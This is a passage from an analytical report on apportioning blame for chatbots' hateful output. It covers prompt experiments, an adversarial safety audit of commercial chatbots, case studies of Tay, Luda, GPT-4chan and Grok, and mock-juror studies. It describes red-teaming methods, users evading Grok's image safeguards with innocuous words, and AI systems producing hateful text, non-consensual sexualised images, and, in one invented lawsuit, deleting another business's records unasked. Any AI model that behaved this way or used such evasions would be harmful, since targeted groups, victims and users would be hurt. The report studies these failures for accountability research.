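A deployer can change a chatbot's behaviour without retraining it by editing the system prompt. *Evaluating Chinese Large Language Models* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2025) measured how much difference this makes. The researchers had four Chinese models write about 240 social groups, using the system prompt to assign various characters or none. They kept the models and their settings the same and collected more than 1.4 million replies.

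Some combinations of character and social group raised toxicity to more than 40 times the same model's default level. These were the most extreme cases, and a large multiple of a very low score can still be low. Earlier research cited by Liu and colleagues found increases of up to sixfold in ChatGPT. The effect also varied with the model, the social group and the wording of the request, so a deployer that tested a character on a few groups could miss its effect on others. Grok's hateful posts in July 2025 also followed a change to its instructions.

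Instructions can also reduce harm, but how well they work depends on the model's earlier training. Li and colleagues told their models to be respectful and avoid stereotypes. On a second set of openings, designed to draw out toxic text, these instructions barely changed the toxicity score of the model trained without 4chan posts (from 31.2 to 31.0) but nearly halved the score of the model trained with 10% 4chan posts (from 46.1 to 24.8).

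Harmful text can also reach the model with a harmless request, for example when a user pastes it in. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) tested telling models to check such text for safety before doing the task. Harmful replies became less frequent in every model, and fell below 5% in several, including Llama3 and GPT-4 Turbo. The models could evidently detect harmful text but often didn't check for it unless told to. The experiment used text from users, but the same instruction might help when the shop's software retrieves a hateful product review, because the review would enter the model's input in much the same way.

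Deployers don't seem to use system prompts much to control hateful output. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (2026) examined 407 leaked or reconstructed system prompts from 62 companies and found that they consisted mostly of operating instructions, with much less about values or refusals. Many companies apparently rely on the developer's post-training to prevent hateful replies. That may be reasonable if the model reliably refuses to write them, but models differ greatly in how reliably they refuse.

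### Tests of finished products

In *Online Harms AI Audit*, Steel, Owen and Bridgman (2026) measured these differences for the Media Ecosystem Observatory, a Canadian research group. In May and June 2026, they tested four well-known chatbots for six kinds of harm listed in a Canadian bill, including fomenting hatred. One AI model played a determined user seeking harmful content, and another judged the replies. The chatbots produced the harmful content in full in 145 of 420 conversations (35%).

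Where possible, the researchers tested each company's model through both its consumer app and its API, which other companies use to build products on the model and which usually has fewer safeguards. For each entry, the table gives the share of 60 conversations that produced harmful content.

| Chatbot | API | Consumer app |
|---|---|---|
| Claude (Anthropic) | 2% | 7% |
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | 62% | 38% |
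| Gemini (Google) | 62% | 67% |
| Meta AI (Meta) | no public API | 5% |

Only a fifth of the conversations concerned hatred, so these are not rates of hateful content. All four of the Claude app's failures involved helping someone make intimate images of a person without that person's consent. Neither Claude's app nor Meta AI's produced hateful content in any of 12 attempts.

In the audit, the same artificial user, with the same goals, got hateful content in one of 60 conversations with Claude's API and 40 of 60 with Gemini's app. The user tried equally hard each time, so whether the provocation worked depended largely on the companies' choices. This limits how far companies can blame users for provoking the chatbot. The audit doesn't show how often chatbots produce hateful content for users who aren't seeking it, because it included no such users.

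The gap also means that deployers can influence safety through their choice of supplier. If the online shop added no safeguards of its own, its chatbot would be about as safe as the API it had chosen. The shop could test an API's safety before choosing it, since the whole audit cost about $42 in API fees, although the researchers also used their own computing equipment.

Differences between an app and an API are harder to interpret. ChatGPT's app did better than its API, but the app mostly ran a smaller model than the one tested through the API. The difference could come from the model, from extra safeguards in the app, or from both.

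Meta AI is the clearest example of an output filter at work. Its filter blocked 87% of the conversations, often at a harmless opening message, and sometimes locked the account for 24 hours. Steel and colleagues did not count harmless requests that the chatbots wrongly refused, so Meta AI may have achieved its low rate by also blocking many harmless requests from ordinary users. A filter can instead send a reply back for revision. Liu and colleagues tried this with the 1,000 requests that had drawn the most toxic replies from Qwen. They had a second model review Qwen's new answers until they were acceptable, which made them much less toxic without retraining.

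A filter can only help if the model produces harmful output for it to block. *Enmo Safety* (2026) put an external safety layer around Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. Without the layer, the model refused every harmful request in three test sets. With the final version of the layer, 2.7% of the model's replies were harmful, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

Good filters can be expensive to develop. Steel and colleagues report that Anthropic had 405 people attack one of its filter systems and paid $95,000 in rewards. No one found a general way around the system in 4,720 hours of attempts.

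Passing a test once is weak evidence of safety. When Steel and colleagues repeated the same test on the same system, the verdicts differed in 27% of cases. During the audit, Google released a new version of one Gemini model. The model's overall failure rate barely changed, from 58% to 62%, but it helped with bullying children in six of six conversations, up from one of six, and with self-harm in four of 12, down from ten of 12. A deployer that had tested for bullying only before the update would have badly underestimated the risk after it.

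### Dividing the causation

The experiments show that the effect of one stage often depends on the others, so it is hard to say how much of the harm each party caused. Suppose the online shop's developer used badly chosen data and the shop wrote bad instructions. Engineers then rerun the same 1,000 conversations with one or both faults removed and count the hateful replies.

| | Good instructions | Bad instructions |
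|---|---|---|
| Good data | 0 | 2 |
| Bad data | 1 | 12 |

A common test of causation compares what happened with what would have happened "but for" a party's fault. There were 12 hateful replies. Without the bad data, there would have been 2, so better data would have prevented 10. Without the bad instructions, there would have been 1, so better instructions would have prevented 11. These effects add up to 21 because 9 of the replies needed both faults. Either party could have prevented those 9 on its own, so the sum counts them twice.

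The two answers are both valid if the question is who could have prevented the harm. Like separate ratings of blame, they can both be high, but they can't be used as shares of a total.

Shapley values, a method from game theory, do produce shares. The method adds the causes one at a time, notes how much each increases the total, and averages over every possible order:

- If the bad data comes first, it adds 1 reply (0 → 1), and the bad instructions then add 11 (1 → 12).
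- If the bad instructions come first, they add 2 replies (0 → 2), and the bad data then adds 10 (2 → 12).

The bad data's share is (1 + 10) / 2 = 5.5 replies and the bad instructions' share is (2 + 11) / 2 = 6.5, for a total of 12. Each share equals the number of replies that fault causes alone plus half of the nine that need both faults.

The shares depend on how one lists the causes. Suppose one employee at the shop wrote the bad instructions and another approved them, and the instructions could not have taken effect without both. There are now three causes, and the same method gives each 4. The developer's share drops from 5.5 to 4 and the shop's rises from 6.5 to 8, although the data, the instructions and the replies are unchanged. Forced-share measures of blame have the same weakness.

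Real data can even give a fault a negative Shapley share. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the 4chan text and the lack of preference training can be treated as two faults, which together raised the toxicity score by 10.6 points, from 38.9 to 49.5. The share of the missing preference training is 12.3 points, and that of the 4chan text is −1.7. The text's share is negative because it lowered toxicity when preference training followed by more than it raised toxicity otherwise, which is no reason to credit the people who posted abuse on 4chan.

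Causal shares don't measure what each party could have known. If the shop told its chatbot to mock customers' beliefs after the developer had warned against such instructions, most people would blame the shop. If the shop only asked for a playful tone, and the developer knew from its own tests that this set off insults but told no one, most people would blame the developer. The counts and the shares of 5.5 and 6.5 could be the same in both cases.

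The shares also leave out how much effort prevention takes. The shop can delete a sentence in a minute, while the developer might need months and a new training run to replace the data. It seems fair to expect more of the party that can prevent the harm more easily, and under some legal rules it likewise matters who could have prevented a harm most cheaply. But the comparison changes if the developer's model also runs in 10,000 other shops. One repair by the developer would then protect all their customers, and could take less effort per hateful reply prevented than 10,000 separate repairs.

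The table below shows what each party can change. The entries on foreseeability and cost are judgements based partly on the experiments. The measured effects can't be compared with each other because they are on different scales and concern different harms.

| Party | Lever | Measured effect | Foreseeability | Cost of prevention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authors of public text | What they post | Planted text shifted a small model's preference by 18.6 points before fine-tuning and 7.4 after | High for organised campaigns, very low for ordinary authors | Low for each author, but nobody can direct them all |
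| Developer, selecting data | How much toxic text to include | 10% 4chan text: toxicity up 8.1 points without treatment, down 11.4 with preference training | High that hate gets in, low for its final effect | High once training is complete |
| Developer, in post-training | What the model learns to refuse | Preference training cut toxicity from 49.5 to 27.5 in a model trained on 4chan text | High | Substantial, but protects every deployer |
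| Company that fine-tunes | Choice of examples, when to stop, testing | Average discrimination scores from 0.00 to 0.70, depending on the model | Low before 2025; since then high for the general risk | Often low, higher if the task itself is harmful |
| Deployer | Choice of model, system prompt, retrieved text | APIs failed in 2% to 62% of attacks; some characters raised toxicity more than 40-fold | High for hostile instructions, lower for innocent ones | Very low for instructions, higher for changing supplier |
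| Whoever runs the output filter | What to block or revise | Meta AI blocked 87% of test conversations and failed in 5% | High | Moderate to high, including harmless messages blocked |
| Owner | Budget, priorities, release date | No experiment isolates it | High, if staff report test results | Money and delay |
| User | What to ask | The same attacks succeeded in 2% to 67% of conversations, depending on the product | High for a user who coaxes, none for an innocent one | None for a user who coaxes |

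## Four cases: Tay, Luda, the 4chan bot and Grok

In an experiment, researchers can change one stage of a chatbot and run it again, but after a public incident, outsiders usually have only the offensive messages and the company's explanation. Four well-documented incidents still give a fair idea of what each chatbot wrote, which stage failed, whom people blamed and who could have prevented the failure.

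### Tay (Microsoft, 2016)

Microsoft released Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016. The chatbot imitated a young American woman, and Microsoft told users that the more they chatted with it, the smarter it would get. Within a day it was praising Hitler, denying the Holocaust and insulting feminists. Microsoft took it offline, brought it back a week later and soon withdrew it for good.

Tay failed at the stage of learning from users. People sent it racist and misogynistic messages, and it began to write in the same way. It would also repeat a sentence on request, so some of its worst tweets were the users' own words. Because it learned from users, Tay is closer than most current chatbots to the self-adjusting elevator that Matthias imagined.

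In its first statement to the press, Microsoft blamed a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay. A day later Peter Lee, a Microsoft vice-president, published an apology. He still described a "coordinated attack", but also admitted a "critical oversight" in Microsoft's preparations and took full responsibility for not foreseeing what happened. In the path model's terms, the first statement was about the users' intentions, and the apology also covered Microsoft's capacity to prevent the harm.

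The press blamed Twitter users for Tay's output more often than it blamed Microsoft. Suárez-Gonzalo, Mas-Manchón and Guerrero-Solé (2019), in *Tay is you. The attribution of responsibility in the algorithmic culture*, analysed 56 stories from 13 Spanish and English-language news sites. Journalists blamed users in 40% of the stories and Microsoft in 17%. About a third of the stories described an orchestrated attack, while 14% described a failure of Tay's machine-learning code. A third treated Tay itself as a human being or a "baby robot" that its abusers had harmed. Only 12% counted women or the ethnic and religious groups that Tay had insulted among those harmed.

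According to the article, the sample runs from April to November 2016, after Lee's apology, so journalists could have quoted what he said about the oversight as easily as what he said about the attack. Suárez-Gonzalo and colleagues conclude that the press adopted Microsoft's version of events. That is plausible, but hostile users did target Tay, and a journalist could have blamed them just from reading the tweets. News stories are also only indirect evidence of what the public thought. Gina Neff and Peter Nagy studied what Twitter users wrote about Tay and found that some saw it as a victim and others as a threat.

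Any one of the hostile users could have stopped, but that would have changed little while others carried on. Microsoft could have prevented nearly all of Tay's hateful posts by removing the repeat function or by checking what Tay had learned before letting it post. In Microsoft's defence, it had already run a similar chatbot, XiaoIce, for some 40 million people in China, apparently without such a scandal. But Microsoft chose to let Tay learn in public from anyone who wrote to it. Suárez-Gonzalo and colleagues argue that users should be accountable for their own messages, but that only Microsoft should be accountable for Tay's.

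### Luda (Scatter Lab, 2021)

In December 2020, the South Korean company Scatter Lab released Luda, a chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old student, on Facebook Messenger. Hundreds of thousands of people talked to it within weeks. When asked about lesbians, Luda said it hated them and found them disgusting. It also made demeaning remarks about Black people and disabled people. Scatter Lab suspended it in January 2021.

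Luda failed because of how Scatter Lab selected its data. The company also ran an app called Science of Love, to which people uploaded private chats with their partners to find out how much affection the messages showed. Scatter Lab used billions of these messages to develop Luda, which picked its replies from about 100 million sentences written by women in their twenties.

This makes the people who wrote the data a more direct cause than usual, because one of these women might have written the exact sentence that Luda sent to a stranger. But she had no control over that, because she wrote it to one person and didn't know a chatbot would reuse it.

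Scatter Lab apologised, said that the remarks did not reflect the company's views, and compared Luda to a child who still had a lot to learn. Critics mostly thought the company had been careless, and few thought it wanted its chatbot to insult lesbians. Its disagreement with the remarks, even if sincere, did not answer their criticism.

At first, much of the criticism was aimed at men in online forums who were sharing ways to draw Luda into sexual conversations. The criticism shifted towards the company as the discriminatory replies spread and people learned where the messages had come from. Lee Jae-woong, a well-known Korean entrepreneur, argued that a company offering a service below society's standards was a bigger problem than the users who abused it. The privacy regulator later fined Scatter Lab for misusing personal data, not for the insults.

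Scatter Lab's chief executive, Kim Jong-yoon, wrote shortly before the suspension that the company had foreseen sexual harassment of the chatbot and had blocked certain words. A list of blocked words can catch slurs, but not contempt expressed in ordinary language. Although nobody could have read all 100 million sentences, Scatter Lab could have asked Luda a few hundred questions about minorities before release, and after Tay it had good reason to do so.

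### The 4chan bot (2022)

Yannic Kilcher, a machine-learning researcher with a popular YouTube channel, built a hateful bot on purpose. He fine-tuned GPT-J, an open language model from the research group EleutherAI, on more than 130 million posts from "Politically Incorrect", a board on the forum 4chan that is notorious for racism and antisemitism. In 2022 he used automated accounts to post the model's output on the same board. It amounted to about 30,000 messages within days, many of them in the board's usual abusive style. Kilcher then published a video about the project and released the model, GPT-4chan, for anyone to download.

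Kilcher chose the data, fine-tuned the model, deployed the bot and owned it, so the blame that might otherwise be divided among selector, developer, deployer and owner all falls on him. No stage failed in the ordinary sense, since the model wrote what he had trained it to write, and no user had to coax it. 4chan's users wrote the posts, academic researchers collected them in a public dataset, and EleutherAI trained GPT-J, but none of them decided to put a bot on the board.

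Under the path model, how much blame Kilcher deserves depends on his reasons, because he acted intentionally. He described the project as a prank and argued that nobody could point to any harm, given how much abuse the board already contained. Lauren Oakden-Rayner, a researcher in medical AI, objected that he had experimented on people without their consent or ethical review. Several hundred people, many of them AI researchers, signed a letter condemning the deployment. The critics blamed Kilcher, and few seem to have blamed the model or the people who had written the posts.

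Kilcher could easily have prevented the harm, for instance by testing the model in private. His argument about the board's existing abuse also doesn't apply to the release of the model, which others could use anywhere. Hugging Face, which hosted the model, blocked further downloads, but by then people had downloaded it more than a thousand times.

### Grok's antisemitic posts (xAI, 2025)

On 4 July 2025 Elon Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok significantly. Four days later Grok was calling itself "MechaHitler", according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). It later said its use of the name was "pure satire". Grok also accused a woman in a screenshot of celebrating the deaths of white children in floods in Texas. When asked who could best deal with such behaviour, it named Adolf Hitler. Harwell and Tiku's *Grok’s Nazi tirade sparks debate*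 reports that it also called for the mass detention of Jews in camps and, when users asked, wrote disturbing sexual scenarios about the liberal activist Will Stancil.

Over the next few days xAI and Musk offered several explanations:

- On 8 July the Grok team deleted posts and said that xAI trained "only truth-seeking". According to CBS News' *Grok, Elon Musk's AI chatbot on X, posts antisemitic comments, later deleted*, it added that X's millions of users helped it to see where training could be improved.
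- On 9 July Musk wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and "too eager to please and be manipulated".
- On 12 July xAI blamed a code change. In the account that Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quotes, an update on the night of 7 July accidentally restored old instructions, which stayed live for 16 hours.
- Also on 12 July, Musk wrote that he had spent hours trying to solve the problem with the system prompt, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* reproduces the post, which seems to blame the training data.

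Musk's remark of 9 July blamed users less than some headlines suggested, such as The Decoder's *Elon Musk blames "user prompts" for Grok's wave of anti-Semitic posts*. Musk called Grok too compliant, which is a fault its developer can correct. But the word "manipulated" implies that someone manipulated it, and Musk didn't mention what had made Grok so compliant.

xAI's account of the code change is the most detailed. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes it on his blog. xAI ran "ablations", removing parts of the instructions to see whether the behaviour disappeared, and identified three passages: a statement that Grok was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", an instruction to reflect the tone and language of the post it was answering, and an instruction to reply like a human and be engaging. According to xAI, these together led Grok to continue the hate speech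 in a thread when it should have refused.

If this is right, users and the instructions jointly caused many of the posts, since neither a hateful thread nor the instruction to match it would have done much harm alone. Nate Persily, a law professor at Stanford, told Harwell and Tiku that an important question was whether mass prodding by users or flawed instructions had produced the rants. By xAI's own account, both did, because the instructions led Grok to respond to the prodding with hateful posts.

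Some critics doubted the account. The historian Angus Johnston called the claims of manipulation "easily falsified", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *xAI apologizes for Grok's extremist antisemitic posts*. He cited a widely shared thread in which Grok itself introduced the antisemitism and users objected. *Chatbot Grok Doesn’t Glitch—It Reflects X* (Beacken and Becker, 2025) points to another instruction, which xAI had published on the code-sharing site GitHub, telling Grok to "not shy away from making politically incorrect claims". This instruction is not among the three that xAI blamed, though it closely resembles one of them.

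The difference matters for blame. If old instructions came back by accident, xAI was careless. If a published instruction caused the output, xAI chose that instruction, though presumably not the praise of Hitler, and critics can ask for its reasons. Tests of other models have shown that changing the instructions can greatly increase toxicity, so either passage could have had a large effect. Only xAI could rerun the system to find out which did.

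Beacken and Becker, who study antisemitism online, also blamed polluted training data and the tolerance of hate speech on X. They concede that they had no access to the training data but consider Grok's behaviour the result of deliberate design. PolitiFact thought that Grok's instructions and the material it drew on had probably both played a role. Musk also blamed the data when he complained about "garbage", but that doesn't shift the blame away from xAI, which had selected the data. Shortly before the outburst, Musk had invited X users to send in "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true" material for Grok's training.

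Evidence on how often users provoked Grok is limited. For *@GROKSET*, Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues (2026) collected about 1.1 million tweets from conversations with Grok between March and October 2025. An automatic classifier marked only 366 of Grok's replies as toxic, or 0.09%. The researchers read these replies and found that Grok was seldom toxic without prompting. Usually a user had asked it to play a character or had written in a hostile tone that it copied, which fits xAI's explanation. But the classifier found no attacks on identity, even though the period included the MechaHitler posts. X had probably deleted most of those posts before the researchers could collect them, so the data are better evidence of Grok's everyday rudeness than of what it posted on 8 July.

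Nobody seems to have counted whom the public blamed. *When AI Echoes Hate*, which analyses reactions on X, comes closest. It was produced by the Blue Square Alliance Against Hate, an American group that campaigns against antisemitism. Disgust peaked on 8 and 9 July, and by 10 July fear had become the most common emotion. The group describes the disgust as outrage at the platform's failure to prevent such language, which suggests that people blamed the company. However, the analysis measured emotions, not blame, and gives no figures for disgust or fear.

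Politicians were much more specific. In a letter to Musk dated 21 July, published by Senator Hickenlooper's office (2025), a bipartisan group of 14 senators and two House members blamed xAI for failing to take reasonable measures. They didn't mention users' prompts as a cause. Most of their questions concerned what the path model calls obligation and capacity. For example, they asked how xAI tested updates and whether it had seen any signs of antisemitism before releasing them. They also asked whether xAI planned versions of Grok for which antisemitic comments would be "a feature rather than a bug", which is a question about intention.

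The letter also mentioned an incident in May 2025, when Grok expressed doubt that the Nazis murdered six million Jews. xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" and promised new checks so that nobody could change Grok's instructions without review. Less than two months later, by xAI's own account, the wrong instructions went live again. After the May incident, xAI could hardly claim that it hadn't foreseen this kind of failure.

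xAI could have prevented the July posts at several stages. The experiments that identified the harmful instructions after the event could have identified them before it, provided that the company tested the live system and not just the instructions it meant to use. A filter might have limited the damage too, since, according to the senators, Grok repeated one neo-Nazi trope more than 100 times in an hour. Users who baited Grok could have stopped, but that wouldn't have prevented the posts in threads where nobody had baited it.

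In another such incident, in November 2025, Grok wrote in French that the gas chambers at Auschwitz had been used for disinfection, a common claim of Holocaust deniers. Prosecutors in Paris added the post to an existing investigation of X.

### Grok's sexualised images (2025–2026)

The next Grok scandal concerned images, not hateful text, but xAI and X blamed users for it much more openly. In late December 2025 xAI made it easier to edit other people's photos on X. Users then used Grok to undress women and children in pictures. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in eleven days, including more than 23,000 of children.

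Musk said that people who used Grok to make illegal images would "suffer consequences". The technology writer Mike Masnick (2026) reports that Musk had earlier joined the trend by having Grok put his head on a picture of someone in a bikini, and had called the result "perfect". In July 2026 xAI sued one of the users.

The two companies made the argument formally when Canada's privacy regulator investigated them. The Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026) quotes them as arguing that "users bear primary responsibility for the content that they generate". They added that "adversarial users" had got around the safeguards with harmless-looking words such as "paint" or "floss". The Commissioner disagreed, because X and xAI had developed the tool, hosted it and made it available as part of a business.

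Users deserve far more blame here than the innocent customers of an online shop would. Someone who asks for a sexual image of a real child does so intentionally and without good reason, and police have arrested several people for it. But however much blame the user deserves, the company is still just as able to refuse the request.

Figures in the Commissioner's report suggest how large that capacity was. The research group AI Forensics found that more than half of a sample of Grok's images from late December showed people in minimal clothing. By mid-January, after xAI had begun to limit the feature, the figure was close to 10%. Bad publicity may have discouraged some users, so the limits may not account for the whole fall. The limits were also incomplete, as *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) cites journalists who found that non-paying users could still use the feature through Grok's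 website and app. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) examined about 50,000 conversations from February and March in which Grok had produced an image. About 3% still contained a sexualised image of a real person who had not consented. Around four-fifths of the targets appeared to be women or girls.

The owner's decisions on staff and priorities may partly explain both scandals. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, cites press reports that Grok's safety team had only two or three members for most of 2025. She also found that X had never assessed Grok in the annual risk reports that European law requires. She concludes that the safeguards "were not missing by accident".

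By early December 2026, Canada had found that both companies broke its privacy law. Ofcom's investigation in Britain (*Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*, 2026) and a European Union case were still open. Virginia and Oregon had sued SpaceX, which now owns xAI (Puri, *Elon Musk's SpaceX Sued by Two US States*, 2026), and New Mexico had sued Musk personally (MadRobot, *New Mexico sues Elon Musk himself*, 2026). All these proceedings concern the images, not the antisemitic posts.

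### Where the blame went

The public might blame whoever was responsible for the stage that failed, the best-known party involved, or whoever the company says was at fault. A case can help show which of these explanations is right only when they point to different parties.

| Case | Who controlled the failed stage | Best-known name | Whom or what the maker blamed | Whom others blamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
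| Tay | Microsoft | Microsoft | Users, then also itself | Users more than Microsoft, in the press |
| Luda | Scatter Lab | Luda itself | Nobody; Luda was still learning | Abusive users, then increasingly Scatter Lab |
| 4chan bot | Kilcher | 4chan | Nobody; he denied any harm | Kilcher |
| Grok's posts | xAI | Musk | Users, old instructions, training data | xAI and Musk |
| Grok's images | xAI and X | Musk | Users | Users, xAI, X and Musk |

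Tay is the best evidence for the company's story. Both the stage that failed and the famous name pointed to Microsoft, yet the press mostly blamed the users. Grok's antisemitic posts are evidence against that story, because Musk's remark about user prompts persuaded neither the senators nor many of the experts reporters consulted. A famous name doesn't seem to be necessary for blame. People blamed Scatter Lab, which few outside South Korea had heard of, and Kilcher, who was far less well known than 4chan. Fame may still affect whom people blame within a company, since the senators addressed their letter to Musk.

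Several things could explain why Microsoft's account succeeded and Musk's did not. Tay's attackers were easy to see, and few people in 2016 had seen such a failure before. In 2025 xAI had already blamed an "unauthorized modification" for an earlier incident, and its explanations changed within days. The evidence also differs, because for Tay it consists of coded news stories and for Grok mostly of statements by politicians and experts, who may be more inclined than reporters to look for someone to hold accountable. Researchers could remove this difference by coding news stories about Grok from July 2025 the way Suárez-Gonzalo and colleagues coded those about Tay.

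Four hand-picked cases cannot establish a general pattern, and these are unusual because they all became notorious. If a company explains a hateful reply so well that people lose interest, the incident is unlikely to become famous. These cases may therefore make such explanations look less effective than they are.

The companies also shifted blame in a way that experiments on scapegoating have hardly tested. Those experiments mostly test whether people shift blame from a company to a machine that seems capable and human. In these cases, the machine seemed gullible. Journalists wrote of Tay as a baby, Scatter Lab compared Luda to a child, and Musk called Grok too eager to please. People put little blame on a machine that seems gullible, but its users look like the culprits, which draws attention away from whoever made it so easy to manipulate.

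## Mock jurors and the share of blame given to the machine

When someone sues over what a chatbot wrote, the chatbot can't be a defendant and has no money to pay damages. A juror who thinks the chatbot was 30% to blame must still divide 100% of the fault among the people and companies in the case. How the juror reassigns that 30% can determine how much the victim receives. Section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code bars a company from arguing in its defence that its AI caused the harm autonomously, but the company may still present evidence that someone else was at fault.

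### The wish to punish a machine

Many people would like to punish the machine. In *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, Lima, Cha and colleagues (2021) recruited 3,315 US residents online for their main study. Each participant read about a harm in medicine or war caused by an AI program, a robot or a human, either supervised or acting alone. On four-point scales that apparently ran from 0 to 3, participants gave the machines average ratings of 1.48 for responsibility and 1.42 for deserved punishment, compared with 2.34 and 2.41 for the humans.

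On average, the same participants thought that punishing a machine would neither deter it nor satisfy the desire for retribution. They also opposed letting machines own assets, though nobody could collect damages from a machine that owned nothing. They were more hopeful about reform, because they thought a machine could learn from its wrongs.

Lima and colleagues suggest that this hope of reform may explain the wish to punish, but their data are evidence against this. Participants who believed in reform didn't want more punishment than others (r = −0.02), whereas those who believed in deterrence did (r = 0.34). Part of the conflict may therefore be disagreement between participants, since a significant number wanted no punishment for the machine.

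Participants also held the manufacturer, the supervisor and the other humans involved responsible, rating each separately. Wanting to punish the machine evidently didn't stop them from blaming people. Jurors have less freedom because the percentages of blame they assign must add up to 100.

### Four lawsuits in three phases

The preregistered experiment by Nguyen and colleagues had 199 participants in the United States. Each judged two of four invented lawsuits, all over a loss of $100,000. In each case, the defendants were a user and Z Inc., the company that had developed and deployed an AI system called GenAIZ. None of the lawsuits involved hateful content.

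| Lawsuit | What happened | What the victim did | Answers that gave the AI some fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake kidnapping | A fan shared fake recordings of an influencer begging for help, and a scammer used one to get money from her husband | The husband paid without phoning her | 15.6% |
| Weight-loss plan | A man followed an AI diet plan and a friend's advice to fast, and damaged his kidneys | He ignored the AI's warning to see a doctor | 9.5% |
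| Leaked manuscript | An editor uploaded a friend's novel to GenAIZ, which later reproduced parts of it for strangers | The author had sent an ordinary PDF | 39.6% |
| Data loss | A restaurant owner asked GenAIZ to fix a website, and it deleted a neighbour's business records | The neighbour had made no backup | 37.1% |

Before they began, participants learned three tests for legally relevant fault. The party must have acted without reasonable care, the harm would probably not have happened otherwise, and harm of that kind must have been foreseeable. The experiment then had three phases:

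1. Participants answered yes-or-no questions about the victim, the deployer and the user, then divided the fault among those three and the AI.
2. They divided the fault again without the AI.
3. They learned how the law would turn their percentages into money, and divided the fault again while a calculator showed the payouts.

The mock jurors were unusual in that all had at least a bachelor's degree and had taken part in at least 100 online studies. Of the 312 people who opened the survey, 94 did not finish it. Participants judged the case alone from a one-paragraph story, with no witnesses, lawyers or deliberation with other jurors.

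### How well the path model predicts fault

The yes-or-no questions came from the path model of blame, so Nguyen and colleagues could check whether jurors' answers predicted the percentages of blame they assigned. The researchers ranked parties that had not caused the harm lowest and parties that had caused it on purpose highest. Parties that had caused it unintentionally fell in between, and ranked higher if they had an obligation to prevent it, the capacity to prevent it, or both.

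In the second phase, when two parties had both caused the harm unintentionally, the one the model ranked higher received at least as much fault in 84% of pairs. Randomly shuffling each juror's percentages would have given 58%. The model was much worse at predicting equal fault. Parties with the same answers received shares within 10 points of each other in only 37% of pairs, compared with 27% by chance.

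The model is therefore better at predicting who gets more of the fault than how much each party gets. If a developer and a deployer both could and should have prevented a slur, the model gives little guidance on how a jury would split the fault.

Even the success with ordering may be somewhat inflated. The survey gave participants a one-line hint for each question, such as that the husband could have phoned his wife, and they divided the fault right after answering. Jurors who had not just worked through the checklist might follow it less closely.

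### Who takes over the AI's share

About 36% of participants assigned some fault to the AI in at least one lawsuit, most often in the two where the company's product had contributed to the harm. One juror gave GenAIZ 65% of the fault for the lost data because it had deleted the files without checking with anyone. Another gave it a smaller share because it could do only what the deployer allowed.

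Participants who saw more of a mind in the AI systems they used every day assigned the AI only slightly more fault, and the difference could be due to chance. Joo found a clearer link, but asked how much of a mind participants saw in the AI in the scenario. In this study of mock jurors, two-thirds of participants also gave everyday AI the lowest possible score for feeling pain and pleasure, so there was little variation to study.

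Once the AI was removed, its share of the blame had to go to someone else. If the deployer is responsible for its AI as an employer is for an employee, the deployer should take on the whole share. If the juror ignores the AI, the other shares should grow in proportion. Three jurors who began with identical percentages for the leaked manuscript show how much the results can differ.

| | Victim | Deployer | User | AI |
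|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three jurors, first phase | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| First juror, second phase | 10% | 55% | 35% | removed |
| Second juror, second phase | 12% | 47% | 41% | removed |
| Third juror, second phase | 25% | 30% | 45% | removed |

The first juror reassigned the AI's entire share of the fault to the company. The second divided it among all the others in proportion to the shares they already had. The third gave the company less fault than before, even though there was now more to divide among the remaining parties.

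Nguyen and colleagues use the term "blame leakage" for fault that moves from the AI to the victim or the user. Of the 97 answers that had given the AI some fault, 71 (73%) then raised the share of the victim, the user or both by more than a small tolerance. Most of these increases only kept the shares in proportion, as the second juror's did. The victim or user gained more than a proportional share in 26 of 95 answers (27%): the victim alone in 10, the user alone in 13, and both in three.

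The victim gained more than a proportional part of the AI's share in only 13 of the 95 answers, and the user did in 16, although the title of the experiment's report, *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, might suggest that victims usually bear that share. The 27% also doesn't show that companies were better off on average, because other jurors may have given the deployer more than its proportional share. One juror wrote, "If a machine cannot be held accountable, then its creator should bear the burden."

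These figures are also hard to apply to a courtroom because a real verdict form never lists the AI, so jurors don't give it a percentage and then take it back. Seeing their first answers may have encouraged participants to scale them up, whereas a juror who starts with three parties might think about the case differently.

### When proportional shares leave the victim with nothing

Even a juror who keeps the blame in proportion can seriously harm the victim. Suppose a customer goads an online shop's chatbot until it replies with racist abuse, then sues for $100,000, and the law allows the claim. Such a juror would assign 30% of the fault to the AI, 15% to the developer, 15% to the shop as deployer, and 40% to the customer.

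Without the AI, the remaining shares add up to 70%, so the juror divides each by 0.7. The developer and the shop now have 21.4% each, and the customer has 57.1%. The customer is now mostly at fault, even though the juror thinks no worse of the customer than before.

The consequences depend on the state. Matthiesen, Wickert & Lehrer's *Contributory Negligence/Comparative Fault Laws in All 50 States* (2018), a law firm's chart last updated in June 2026, lists ten states where a victim's fault generally only reduces the damages. In 25 states, victims who are more than 50% at fault generally receive nothing, and in ten others, so do victims who are exactly 50% at fault. Four states and the District of Columbia generally deny damages to a victim with any fault at all, and South Dakota has its own rule.

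The table shows what the customer would receive under three of these rules.

| What happens to the AI's 30% | Customer's share | Damages only reduced | Nothing above 50% | Nothing at 50% or above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's share grows in proportion | 57.1% | $42,857 | $0 | $0 |
| The three parties split it equally | 50% | $50,000 | $50,000 | $0 |
| The two companies split it | 40% | $60,000 | $60,000 | $60,000 |

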